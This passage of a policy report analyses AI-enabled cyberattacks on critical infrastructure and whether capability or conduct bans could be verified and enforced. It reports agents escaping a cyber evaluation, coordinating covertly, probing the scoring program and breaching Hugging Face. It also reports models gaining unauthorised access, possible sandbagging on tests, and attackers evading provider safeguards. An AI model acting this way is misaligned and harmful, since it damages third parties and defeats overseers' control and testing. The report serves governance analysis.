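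These doubts are mostly about how independently the AI acted, not whether the campaign took place. Unlike outsiders, Anthropic could see the attackers' sessions with its model, but it also had a commercial interest in showing that its models were powerful and that it was watching for misuse. Even if the AI did well under 80 percent of the work, the case shows that an AI agent can do much of the technical work of real espionage. It does not show that the agent could have worked without human operators or disrupted any systems.

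### Agents that broke out of their tests

The *International AI Safety Report*, a review by more than 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio, found in February 2026 that nobody had reported an attack that was autonomous from start to finish. GTG-1002 was consistent with this finding because people had directed it. The finding became outdated about five months later.

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had escaped from an internal cyber security evaluation. METR investigated and found that the roughly 700 attackers belonged to a group of about 1,200 agents. These agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. The attackers' main aim seems to have been to find out how the evaluation's scoring program worked. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* probably refers to this case when it describes a recent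 swarm of agents that carried out an entire intrusion over several days.

The agents' attack on Hugging Face was an autonomous attack, in the ordinary sense, on a real company. Hugging Face is also arguably a critical system, since much other software depends on the models and data it hosts. The attack still falls short of what advocates of red lines fear most, because OpenAI had given the agents hacking tasks and supplied computing power on a scale few criminal groups could afford, and because the breach did not cut off a public service.

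Later in July Anthropic disclosed another case, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations after a configuration error left a testing environment connected to the internet. AISI found during one of its evaluations that agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations", and later examined why Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack. The breach of the Australian health data portal was another such case.

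These incidents are better evidence about autonomy than GTG-1002 is, because no attacker was guiding the agents and the developers had records of what the agents did. They are weaker evidence about what criminals can do, since a criminal would usually have to get past the safeguards on a public model and would want a particular victim, not whichever one an agent happens to reach.

### Utilities, freezers and government services

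The clearest AI-assisted attempt on operational technology described so far is the failed attack on a Mexican water utility in January 2026. It shows that an AI model can help someone find industrial systems worth attacking, but a single failure does not show whether a model can help them complete the attack.

That autumn, attacks on shop refrigeration showed that some industrial systems take little skill to breach. In October, attackers took over refrigeration controls in hundreds of French shops, and on 2 November they struck in at least six European countries. They set some freezers to 50°C, and some of the French units caught fire, according to Hindustan Times' *Europe supermarket cyberattacks*. Many of the controllers were old, connected directly to the internet and protected by weak or default passwords. The Korea Times' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to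 know* (2026) reports no evidence that AI was involved.

The freezer attacks show that people can already cause physical damage at hundreds of sites without AI, so an AI agent that did the same would not demonstrate a new kind of attack. It might, however, let one person attack more kinds of equipment in less time. Forescout, a security company, found nearly 5,000 systems from one manufacturer exposed online in the week before the November attacks.

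The NCSC has reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks on ordinary networks since September 2026, some of which compromised systems or put services out of action. The attackers used AI models to run conventional hacking tools and adjust each attempt based on the result of the last. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* notes that they exploited familiar weaknesses and gained no ability that ordinary attackers lacked. They did gain speed and persistence at low cost, which an attack on hundreds of small utilities would need.

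On 26 November Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits to millions of people, detected an attempt to break into its systems. It took several services offline as a precaution, but payments continued, according to The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026). Four days later, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack. The government has not said which tools or how they helped, and the investigation is unfinished. As with Colonial Pipeline, at least some of the disruption came from the victim's decision to shut down its own services, so an AI-assisted intruder might interrupt a service without gaining control of it.

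### The Five Eyes warning

On 22 June 2026 the heads of six cyber security agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand predicted that frontier models would transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026).

The agencies gave no figures, cited no tests and did not say what would count as a transformation. They may have had secret intelligence, but readers cannot assess it. AISI later wrote that the large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April had prompted international warnings, so its range results were probably part of the basis for the statement. The statement was addressed to business leaders and mostly urged them to install updates faster, replace old systems and prepare for breaches, which is sensible advice whether or not the forecast is right.

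Zero Energy gives the forecast some support. Less than six months after the statement, AI models solved a cyber range that AISI had expected to last through 2026. But better results on a range do not necessarily mean more successful attacks, and the forecast is too vague to score.

The NCSC made a more specific prediction in November, that AI-powered malware was highly likely to feature in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028. Even this could come true without an autonomous attack, for example if a gang used a model to write part of its malware and then broke into a hospital in the usual way.

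### Which stages of an attack AI has completed

An attack on a power grid or water supply has several stages, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Stage | In the tests described | In the real cases described |
|---|---|---|
| Finding unknown flaws | Shown, including in hardened browsers and operating systems | Shown in defenders' work under Project Glasswing |
| Getting in from outside | Little tested, since the main ranges start inside | Shown by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, and by GTG-1002 with human direction |
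| Taking over an office network | Shown on The Last Ones and Zero Energy | Partly shown, in the same two cases |
| Evading an active security team | Not shown | Unclear |
| Controlling industrial equipment | Shown in simulation and in a laboratory | Not shown; the attempt in Mexico failed |
| Overcoming safety systems and operators | Not shown | Not shown |
| Keeping a large outage going | Not shown | Not shown |

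No single test or incident covers the whole sequence. A model that can separately find a flaw, cross an office network and operate a pump may still fail when it has to do all three on an unfamiliar network while engineers try to remove it. Most of the difficulty in causing the catastrophic blackout GovAI describes is in the stages at the bottom of the table, so current evidence falls far short of showing that AI could cause such a blackout.

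Among the attacks a red line might cover, a simple attack repeated against 300 small water utilities is a more pressing case than a technically sophisticated attack on a national grid. Many utilities of that size would have no security team to evade, and their slow repairs would prolong the outage. An agent would still have to reach the controls and get past any safety systems, but it could skip the utilities where this proved difficult. Repeating a simple attack many times is also closer to what AI systems have already done.

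## Whether evidence can separate offensive from defensive capability

A small water utility that feared an attack on hundreds of utilities at once could use an AI agent to find its own old flaws first. The agent would scan the utility's computers, try known exploits and report which ones worked. An attacker's agent would take much the same steps before shutting off the water. Security specialists call tools that are useful for both attack and defence dual-use. A ban on systems able to attack the utility would also remove the system that protects it, unless regulators had evidence they could use to distinguish the two.

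### From finding a flaw to causing damage

Attackers and defenders search for software flaws using the same methods and skills. After finding one, a defender tells the maintainers, while an attacker keeps quiet. Even repairing a flaw can help attackers, who compare the new version of the program with the old one to find the flaw, then look for people who have not updated.

The next step is to prove that someone could exploit the flaw. Overloaded maintainers want proof because it shows which reports deserve attention, and an input that crashes the program is often enough. An attacker usually needs an exploit that takes control of the computer, works on many versions of the program and avoids detection. Most maintainers don't need all that, so offensive and defensive work overlap a little less at this step. But the companies that make browsers and operating systems write full exploits to check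 whether their own protections would stop them.

Companies also pay penetration testers, who act like intruders but have a letter from the owner listing which systems they may attack and when. EU law requires some large banks to commission such tests on live systems.

Some penetration testers stay hidden in a network for weeks to find out whether the security team notices. Cobalt Strike, a commercial product for this work, became so popular with ransomware gangs that in 2023 its maker and Microsoft obtained an American court order to disrupt pirated copies. But testers remove their tools and leave on an agreed date. Hardly any defender needs access that survives the owner's attempts to remove it, or that lasts for years, as Volt Typhoon's did in some American networks.

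Defenders have little reason to cause damage, though they occasionally do so on their own equipment. In 2007, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a diesel generator with remote commands to show utilities that it was possible. A defender would almost never do this on a working grid. The ability to cause damage is still hard to separate from the ability to operate the grid, because an intruder who has reached the controls may only need to open circuit breakers that operators open routinely. A model that can run a substation can therefore probably also black out a district.

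What attackers and defenders want therefore differs most at the last step of an attack, which may take only ordinary skills, and is nearly the same at the early steps, which take rarer ones. This is a serious problem for a capability ban, because a test of skill will not reliably identify attackers at either stage.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran a contest from 2023 to 2025 that came close to testing whether engineers can build an AI system for defence alone. Teams built systems that found and repaired flaws in open-source software without human help. For the final, the organisers planted 63 flaws in software that included programs important to infrastructure and healthcare, and seven systems worked on it for about 143 hours. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found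 54 of these flaws and repaired 43, taking 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. They also found 18 real flaws already in the software and wrote patches for 11.

The organisers designed the scoring to favour repair. A patch earned up to six points and a proof of a flaw up to two (Zhang, Park and colleagues, *SoK*, 2026). In DARPA's earlier contest, from 2014 to 2016, teams wrote exploits against their opponents as well as patches. The semifinal of the newer contest still required a system to prove a flaw itself before its patch could count. The final dropped this rule, so a system that was good at repairs but poor at finding flaws could score.

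Even so, the contest depended on proofs written by the competing systems, because the organisers judged each patch by running it against the proofs from all the teams. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, only three of the 11 patches for real flaws were made without a proof. Andrew Carney, who managed the contest, said there was evidence that finding a flaw may help a system to repair it. If he is right, a developer who removed a model's ability to find flaws might also make it worse at fixing them.

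The systems also found flaws they could not fix. Six of the 18 real flaws were in programs written in C, a language common in operating systems and industrial equipment, and CyberScoop reported that the systems patched none of the six. The maintainers of one program had found and repaired the flaw themselves. DARPA said the teams were reporting the real flaws to maintainers. Until the maintainers fixed them, several zero-days found in a contest designed purely for defence would have been useful to attackers.

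The third-placed team, Theori, relied mainly on Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. These were general-purpose models that anyone could buy, not ones specialised for defence. The system was defensive because of the software Theori built around them and the task DARPA set.

DARPA arranged for all seven systems to become open source. An attacker who downloads one can discard the patches and keep the proofs, although turning a crash into a working exploit takes further skill. Attackers and defenders also face the same costs. DARPA put the cost at about $152 per successful task, which could be a proof, a patch or the assessment of a report. Dividing the total spending of $359,000 by the 54 flaws that the systems repaired, both planted and real, gives about $6,600 per flaw, but this includes seven teams doing much of the same work.

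The contest is good evidence that defenders benefit from capable models, but weak evidence about whether anyone can remove their offensive capability. The organisers never measured how well the same systems could attack.

### What each kind of evidence proves

A benchmark score measures a single skill, such as finding a flaw in a given program. Testers can easily repeat the test and compare models, but they can't tell from a high score whether a model is meant for attack or defence, since a good defensive model would score well too. The score can also be a poor measure of ability. A model may do well because the answers were in its training data, which is why the organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge wrote most of the flaws specially for the competition. It may do badly because testers gave it poor tools or too little time, because it refused the task, or because it deliberately underperformed.

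Results on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, are better evidence that a model can carry out a whole attack. But a company testing its own network would also choose a model that did well on them, so these results don't show whether a model is meant for attack or defense either. A simulated network may also be easier or harder to attack than a real one.

An uplift study compares what people achieve with and without a model. Researchers might ask 100 novice volunteers to break into the same simulated network and let half of them use the model. This is closer to what a regulator needs to know, because it measures the difference that access makes. A matching study could measure how much faster defenders repair flaws with the model. If the model raised the novices' success rate from 5 to 40 percent but made defenders only 10 percent faster, the regulator would have a reason to restrict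 it.

Such a comparison would still need judgment, because nobody knows how many break-ins one faster repair prevents. Volunteers with an afternoon may also achieve less than criminals with months. A new model can make the result obsolete. A study of novices is also weak evidence about experts, who might gain almost nothing from the model or use it to attack fifty targets at once.

Training records can show what a developer intended. A company that rewarded its model for staying hidden in other people's power networks would struggle to claim a defensive purpose. Most records will be more ambiguous, since developers of defensive tools also train models on exploits. A record with no exploits does not prove that a model is harmless, because training in ordinary programming also helps it find flaws. The tools connected to a model are often more informative. A model that can send commands to pumps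 is more dangerous than the same model limited to reading code, but users can add tools after a regulator's inspection.

Safeguards change what most users can do with a model without changing its underlying ability. In Anthropic's test of its access tiers, for example, a regulator who saw only the results under the public safeguards would have underestimated the model's ability. The results under Red Team Access alone would have led the regulator to overestimate the danger from an ordinary account. Refusals are also weak evidence if attackers can get around them.

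Usage logs are the best evidence of what people do with a model, but a provider has them only for models it hosts. Users can lie in their prompts, as the spies in GTG-1002 did. An attacker can also divide a job among several accounts so that each part looks harmless, and an honest penetration tester's log may look like an attacker's.

Documents can show whether a particular test was legitimate. A utility can confirm that it signed a contract, and a software maintainer can confirm that a researcher reported earlier flaws. But criminals forge documents, and a genuine contract to test one utility does not stop a tester from attacking another. A student who finds and reports a flaw on her own has no contract, so strictly requiring paperwork would make her look guilty. Documents prove even less about governments, because a military unit can describe almost any research on attacks as defensive,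 sometimes accurately.

The most useful evidence for telling attack from defence concerns particular acts: whose network someone entered, with whose permission and with what effect. A court applying a conduct ban or a provider that controls access can use this evidence. An authority enforcing a capability ban has to decide before anyone acts, so it would depend mostly on benchmark scores, cyber-range results and uplift studies, which measure abilities that attackers and defenders both want.

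### What the EU Code requires

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must produce much of this evidence. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the Code's safety chapter far more demanding than current industry practice. For cyber offence, companies must write scenarios of how their model might contribute to an attack, test the model, and estimate how likely and severe the harm would be.

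The European Commission's Code accepts methods such as benchmarks, simulations and human uplift studies, and also requires some open-ended testing. Testers must get at least as much out of the model as the attackers in the scenario could, and must guard against the model hiding its abilities. They need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and the Code suggests giving them at least 20 working days to test for most risks. Independent evaluators must also test the model unless it is no more dangerous than one already assessed or the company cannot find anyone qualified.

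The company must also attack its own safeguards. Its report to the EU's AI Office must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. This comparison is one of the Code's better ideas because it shows how much a model's safety depends on measures that somebody might remove. The report must include at least five random samples from each relevant test, so officials can see what the model did as well as its score. It must also describe how people have used the model and how the company expects them to use it.

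The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable. Its risk tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. The company must also leave a safety margin. If the risk is unacceptable, it must withhold or restrict the model and add safeguards before assessing the risk again.

This procedure does not let a company weigh benefits to defenders against the risk. A recital comes closest, encouraging methods that reduce danger while "maintaining beneficial capabilities", with an example from biomedicine. An appendix lists the "offence-defence balance" among the possible sources of risk. On that basis, a company could lower its risk estimate by arguing that giving defenders early access makes a successful attack less likely. That seems a fair reading, but the company would get credit only for protection against attacks that its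 own model makes possible. It would get no credit if the model helped a hospital repair a flaw that criminals were exploiting without AI.

The Code would be more useful if it required a separate estimate of the defensive benefit, with the same outside checks. An official who sees only the risk cannot tell whether withholding the model would leave hospitals worse off. There is a good reason for the omission, though, because companies have a strong incentive to exaggerate benefits, and outsiders could not check most of the flaws that Anthropic and its partners counted in Project Glasswing.

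### Why most flagged sessions would be innocent

When malicious sessions are rare, even a good detector for monitoring customers can flag mostly innocent ones. In a hypothetical example, one session in 10,000 is malicious, and a detector flags 95 percent of malicious sessions and 1 percent of the rest. Out of a million sessions, it would flag 95 of the 100 malicious ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 innocent ones. Only 95 of the 10,094 flagged sessions, or 0.94 percent, would be malicious.

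The detector is informative, since a malicious session is 95 times as likely to set it off as an innocent one. But innocent sessions outnumber malicious ones 9,999 to 1, so even among flagged sessions they outnumber them about 105 to 1. If reviewers spent ten minutes on each flagged session, they would need almost 1,700 hours, about a year's work for one person, to find 95 attackers, and they would still miss the five who were never flagged.

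A provider can improve these odds by reducing false alarms. If it cut the false-alarm rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent and still caught 95 percent of attackers, the malicious share of flagged cases would rise to 8.7 percent. It could instead keep the 1 percent rate and check flagged cases for a second sign of trouble. If 90 percent of the flagged attackers showed this sign but only 1 percent of the flagged innocents did, about 86 attackers and 100 innocents would remain, so 46 percent of the remaining cases would be malicious.

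The second sign must be a different kind of evidence. Another classifier reading the same conversation would tend to flag the same penetration testers, because it would be reacting to the same commands. Evidence that the target belongs to a power company that has hired nobody to test it would help more. A stolen payment card, a false identity or a connection to computers used in earlier attacks would also help. Checking who customers are in advance changes the share of malicious sessions among the accounts being screened. If one in 100 sessions from unverified accounts were malicious, about half of the sessions the original detector flagged would be malicious, even without a second sign.

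How a provider responds to a flag should depend on these odds. Blocking a request for a few minutes does little harm to a programmer who can rephrase it, but closing the account or telling the police on evidence that is wrong 99 times in 100 would be unjust. Most of those wrongly penalized would be security professionals, because their ordinary work looks most like an attack, and they are the people access controls are supposed to help.

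### Earlier rules on hacking tools

Governments tried to separate offensive from defensive software well before frontier models existed. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which now has 42 members, coordinates national controls on exports of weapons and dual-use technology. In 2013 its members added controls related to "intrusion software", roughly software that evades a computer's protections to take data or run outside commands. One aim was to restrict sales of commercial spyware such as FinFisher to repressive governments.

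Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement required licences for products that generate, deliver or command intrusion software, and for the technology needed to develop it, but not for the intrusion software itself. When the United States proposed to apply these controls in 2015, security companies objected that the rule would cover their own work. Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* reports that Symantec and FireEye thought the definition included legitimate protective products, which also reach into other programs and change their code. The control on technology would have covered exploits that researchers write to prove that a flaw exists. Just Security pointed out how hard it was to write a rule that covered the FinFisher spyware but not automatic updaters or information about vulnerabilities.

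The Commerce Department withdrew its proposal and said in March 2016 that it had asked the other members to drop the control on technology, according to Wiggin and Dana's *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software*, but any change needed the consent of all 41 members at the time. By December 2017 the members had kept the control but exempted technology that people share to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks, as Katie Moussouris, who took part in the talks, explained in The Hill. Virus Bulletin's *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017) welcomed the change because the old wording could also have stopped defenders from sharing the tools used to control botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers.

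The American version took effect in 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls* describes a rule that broadly permits legitimate security work but restricts exports for malicious purposes or to certain governments. The rule is so complicated that the Commerce Department had to publish long answers to common questions.

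The exemptions depend on the sender's purpose, so the same technical details can be exempt when a researcher sends them to a vendor for repair and controlled when he sells them to a spy agency. This works reasonably well for a file with a known recipient. It would be much harder to apply to an AI model, because a company that sells access to thousands of customers cannot know in advance what each will ask for.

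Criminal law took a different approach in the Budapest Convention, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty that requires its parties to criminalise the misuse of hacking tools. The drafters decided against covering only tools designed exclusively for crime, because they thought prosecutors would rarely be able to prove that. They also decided against covering every tool and relying on the user's intent alone. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* calls the result "a reasonable compromise". Under Article 6, the tool must be designed or adapted primarily for committing an offence, which "will usually exclude dual-use devices". The accused must also specifically intend that someone use the tool to commit an offence. Tools made for authorised testing are exempt.

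The UN adopted a similar rule in its own cybercrime convention in December 2024. Article 11 of the *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (Council of the European Union, 2025) repeats the tests of primary design and intent and the exemption for authorised testing. A state can also opt out of most of the article, but not the ban on supplying passwords and other means of access.

Neither treaty would cover the developer in the hypothetical blackout, because a general-purpose model is not primarily a criminal tool and the company had no criminal intent. The gang's June subscription would probably not be covered either, since the gang intended a crime but the model was not designed or adapted for one. If the gang had instead modified an open-weight model mainly to break into utilities, it could have met both tests before any attack. This narrow case is the closest existing criminal law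 comes to a capability ban on AI.

The exemptions for defenders depend heavily on permission. EFF, a digital rights group, warned that several offences in the UN convention could apply to researchers who look for flaws without prior authorisation, and wanted a clearer requirement of malicious intent. An article in CyberScoop made the same complaint about access "without right". Under this wording, a student who finds and reports a flaw might be a criminal, while a large security company with contracts would be safe. An AI treaty that copied the exemption would have the same problem, but requiring malice would excuse a company whose AI agent broke into a hospital's systems by accident.

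### What theories of arms control predict

The difficulty is greater between states, because a government must judge a rival's tools but cannot question the rival's engineers. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis studied how steps that make one country safer can make others less safe. He argued that the danger depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether observers can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. If observers can tell them apart, a country can protect itself without alarming its neighbours, and states can agree to ban the offensive weapons; otherwise, even a peaceful country's preparations look threatening.

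Jervis accepted that the distinction often depends on circumstances. Egypt needed anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive, to protect its attacking troops in 1973. Some cyber defences are easier to classify. A utility that installs patches, keeps backups and trains its staff to work valves by hand threatens nobody. A government that trains a model to find flaws in grid software may have the same defensive aim, but a rival that runs the same software cannot know that.

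Whether attack is easier than defense depends largely on how fast defenders install patches. Operators of old industrial equipment patch slowly, so models that find flaws in it fit the case Jervis considered most dangerous, in which attackers have the advantage and nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask why states have managed to control some dual-use technologies but not others. They note that every modern arms control agreement has limited something with some civilian use, so dual use alone cannot explain the failures. They attribute the difference to a combination of how easily observers can distinguish military from civilian uses and how widely the technology is integrated into armed forces and the civilian economy.

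Inspectors can learn enough from a distance if a technology's military and civilian versions look different. Otherwise they must examine it closely, and if the technology is widely integrated, they will also see commercial and military secrets. Uranium enrichment is easier to inspect than a widely integrated technology. Inspectors have to go inside the plants because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, but there are few such plants and they are fairly separate from the rest of the economy. Inspection has the worst prospects when a technology is both hard to distinguish and widely integrated, because any inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would reveal more than states could accept.

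Frontier models fit this worst case quite closely. Programmers, banks and hackers use the same models, and nobody can recognise an attack model by looking at its data centre. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of chips in a few places, which are easier to monitor than the software. But monitoring the chips can show only that a company is training a powerful model, not whether anyone will use it to attack a grid. A treaty that limited the chips would also restrict medicine and programming.

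A specialised agent built to disrupt substations would be closer to the theory's easier cases, since it has little civilian use and a state could give it up without harming its economy. Inspectors would still have to find it, which may be no easier than finding any other secret program. The theory is a weaker objection to a conduct ban, because a state can promise not to black out a city without opening its technology to inspection.

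### Judging the whole system

If regulators cannot tell a model's purpose from the model alone, they could judge the whole system, including the tools connected to the model, its safeguards and the people allowed to use it. The Code of Practice already moves towards this approach in one of its recitals, under which companies recognise that risk assessment should consider, as far as they can foresee, the other software around a model and the computing power available to it.

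A regulator could quickly distinguish between some offensive and defensive systems, even if they were built on the same model. One might be a repair service that accepts code only from a program's maintainers, runs the model on isolated computers and returns patches without the exploits. The other might be an agent that anyone can rent anonymously, with open internet access and tools for moving through networks. The systems in the AI Cyber Challenge resembled the repair service in their isolation. According to Zhang and colleagues, each worked in an isolated network with access to little more than the contest's interface, the software it needed and the AI models.

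This is the most promising approach for hosted models, because the provider controls most of the parts and can record how people use them. It would let regulators approve the repair service without approving the anonymous agent. They could save effort by concentrating on systems that can act on live networks or industrial equipment, where defenders' legitimate needs are narrower.

The approach has a serious weakness as a basis for a red line, because approval applies to one combination of model, safeguards, tools and users, and people can change that combination. A thief who steals the model leaves the safeguards behind, and somebody who downloads an open-weight model chooses their own tools and users. A regulator assessing such a model would have to consider the most dangerous system that a likely attacker could build with it, which again requires testing what the model can do. The Code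 partly reflects this by counting versions with few or no safeguards as part of the model whose risk the company must assess.

A well-designed system can also fail. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to be working inside a controlled evaluation, and a regulator who read only the evaluation's description might have approved it. Inspectors would need to test the isolation and monitoring as thoroughly as they test the model.

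States could try to turn this approach into a narrow capability ban that covers only systems whose training, tools and instructions all serve to disrupt other people's infrastructure. Defenders would lose very little, and the ban could cover a specialised weapon before anyone used it. But the criminals in the hypothetical blackout used a general-purpose agent, which became a forbidden system only when they gave it its goal in October. Against them, the ban would apply hardly any earlier than a conduct ban.

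## Whether violations could be detected, attributed and punished

The grid operator in the hypothetical blackout would know within seconds that two million people had lost power. It would take longer to establish that an intruder was responsible, who the intruder was and whether a government had given the orders. A conduct ban depends on this work, called attribution, because nobody can punish an unknown attacker. A capability ban depends more on verification, which means checking, preferably before any harm is done, whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it.

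### Tracing an attack

Investigators begin with the victim's computers. They copy the malware, reconstruct the intruder's commands and note which machines the intruder connected from. Those machines usually belong to another victim or a hosting company, so investigators need the owner's records to trace the connection further. They also compare the code and servers with those from earlier attacks. The best evidence often comes from an informant, an intercepted message or a payment. American investigators traced Colonial Pipeline's ransom through public Bitcoin records and recovered about $2.3 million a month after the attack.

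Evidence from a cyberattack usually leads investigators to machines first and people later. Linking those people to a government takes evidence that they worked for it or acted on its orders, and intelligence agencies that have such evidence may not want to reveal how they got it. Attackers also plant false clues. The malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics contained code that pointed to North Korea, but the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers.

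The time between an attack and the first formal accusation by a government other than the victim's, or by the victim's own government in the American cases, has varied enormously:

| Attack | Accused | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | The criminal group DarkSide | 3 days |
| American water utilities, November 2023 | Hackers linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards | About a week |
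| Viasat's satellite internet network, February 2022 | Russia | About 11 weeks |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Russia's military | Nearly 8 months |
| Triton malware at a Saudi petrochemical plant, 2017 | A Russian government research institute | About 3 years |
| Ukrainian power companies, December 2015 | Russian military intelligence | More than 4 years |

In the two fastest cases, the attackers wanted to be identified. A ransomware gang has to identify itself to get paid, and the hackers at the water utilities left their group's name on the screens. The other cases were slow partly for political reasons. Ukraine blamed Russia within days of the 2015 blackout, but its allies took years to do so formally. A conduct ban could shorten that delay if it committed states to examine the evidence together by a fixed date, but it could not make a careful attacker easier to find.

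### When an agent carries out the attack

AI could make attribution easier if the attackers use a hosted model. In the hypothetical case, the provider has the group's payment details, every command the agent sent and the prompt in which the group asked it to cut off the region's electricity. Investigators rarely get such direct evidence of intent. The group may have opened its account under a stolen identity, but the provider could match its records to the utility's, perhaps within hours.

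The model provider would have no evidence if the group ran an open-weight model on rented machines. The hosting company would know who paid and where the traffic went, but hosts do not normally read what their customers run. If the group used its own computers, even those records would not exist. Code may also become less useful as a clue, because an agent that writes new tools for each target leaves investigators less to compare with earlier attacks, and several gangs that use the same model may leave similar code. Attribution would be harder but still possible, since investigators could trace the money and the servers, and somebody might talk.

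### What inspectors could check under a capability ban

A model that violates a capability ban may leave no trace outside its data centre until somebody uses it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, write that inspectors would have to confirm that a developer's declared work is genuine and follows the rules, and that there is no undeclared work in known or hidden data centres. A developer that wanted to cheat would exploit the weakest of these checks.

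The working paper, from the research organisation RAND, describes six sources of evidence:

- security features inside AI chips that record traces of what the chips did
- network taps that copy the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, power use, so that inspectors can see whether the declared work accounts for all of it
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
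- interviews with staff
- the parties' own intelligence agencies

Whistleblowing and interviews need no new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how well they keep the secret. The chip features, taps and sensors could give inspectors far more detail, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around them until engineers make substantial progress on many problems.

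Technical work in 2026 has addressed parts of that list. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record a computing cluster's traffic for later checks that both sides could trust. The device exists only as a schematic design, and the proposal does not address hidden data centres. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) includes a way to check a chip's location by timing its replies to trusted servers. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The same paper suggests auditing how much computing power cloud companies rent to each customer.

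Inspectors could also visit in person. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as possible now, although visits need a lot of staff and there is no monitoring between them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that this kind of access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. They assume strong political will, which the talks between Washington and Beijing have not yet shown.

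Once inside, inspectors could examine the training records. They could check that a record is genuine by repeating a sample of the training steps and comparing the results. They could then jointly test the finished model on a cyber range, although the developer might have trained it to fail such tests.

These methods are much better suited to monitoring a model's training than its use. Baker and colleagues cover activities that occupy thousands of chips for several months, and accept that a frontier model might be dangerous even when used on a smaller scale. AISI's results suggest that this concern is justified. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy range cost $168. At a hypothetical $2 per chip-hour, that would pay for 84 chip-hours, whereas 5,000 chips running for three months use almost 11 million. Inspectors might catch a state secretly training a new frontier model, but they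 would probably not notice it using an existing one to attack a grid.

Consumer graphics cards are a further gap. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which surveys ways to verify and enforce agreements through hardware, covers specialised AI chips and leaves consumer cards to later research. A capability ban would have to deal with those cards if it also applied to modest agents that can exploit old flaws in water utilities.

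Nuclear inspectors working under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles could tell one type of missile from another by measuring neutrons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that no comparable measurement reveals a model's potential for harm in advance. Researchers are learning to interpret models' internal workings, but they can't yet do it well enough to settle a dispute between experts, let alone between governments.

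### Why states would resist inspection

A realistic joint test could give away secrets. Testers need a flawed grid controller to find out whether a model can break into it. The model may already have learned about a published flaw during training, but a government that supplied a secret one would give its rival an exploit. A very capable model might also discover a zero-day during the test, and both governments could use it before the manufacturer released a patch. Each side would also learn from the results how strong the other was.

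Baker and colleagues suggest that some checks could take place on small computer clusters that both sides have secured, so inspectors would see the result without seeing the model or the data. Nobody has yet shown that such a cluster could withstand a determined intelligence service. The two governments would also have to agree on the test, and a developer who knew its contents could prepare the model for it.

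A test proves little about what the developer does with the model afterwards. The developer could copy the model onto a few drives and train the copy on attacks, which takes far less computing power than the original training. Chip features and network taps might prevent this by allowing the model to run only on monitored chips, but they would not help with an open-weight model that anyone can download. Inspectors would therefore need some form of continuous access, the kind of access that companies with trade secrets and governments with military secrets have most reason to refuse.

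### What providers can see, and what they lose

Access controls are easier to check because the provider already keeps many of the records. These can include the customer's requests, the tools the agent used and the identity documents the customer supplied. An auditor could select accounts with access to dangerous functions and check whether the provider had followed its own rules. However, the auditor couldn't tell from the logs whether a customer had permission to enter a network, and false alarms can outnumber real attacks.

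The Paris Peace Forum's July 2026 white paper, *Bridging the Evidence Gap on AI Misuse in Cyberspace*, explains that developers can see what attackers try to make a model do but rarely whether it worked. Companies that monitor networks can see an intruder moving between machines, and those that protect individual computers can see which files the intruder opens, but neither can usually tell whether AI was involved. Developers of open-weight models can see almost nothing of how their models are used once they publish the weights. Grey-market dealers also open large numbers of accounts fraudulently and resell anonymous access, so the provider sees the prompts without knowing who wrote them.

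The forum, a French organisation that brings together governments, companies and civil society, proposed to combine five kinds of data:

- attempts at misuse that developers have seen
- signs of AI-enabled attacks on networks and computers
- data on which flaws attackers are exploiting, and how soon after a repair appears
- prices and products on criminal markets
- anonymous records of the harm to hospitals, infrastructure and other victims

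It planned to publish an annual index from November 2026 and to brief bodies such as the UN's Global Mechanism. Better data would help governments decide which attacks a rule should cover. For example, if the records showed that AI mostly helped criminals reach more small utilities, a threshold based on novel exploits would seem a poor choice.

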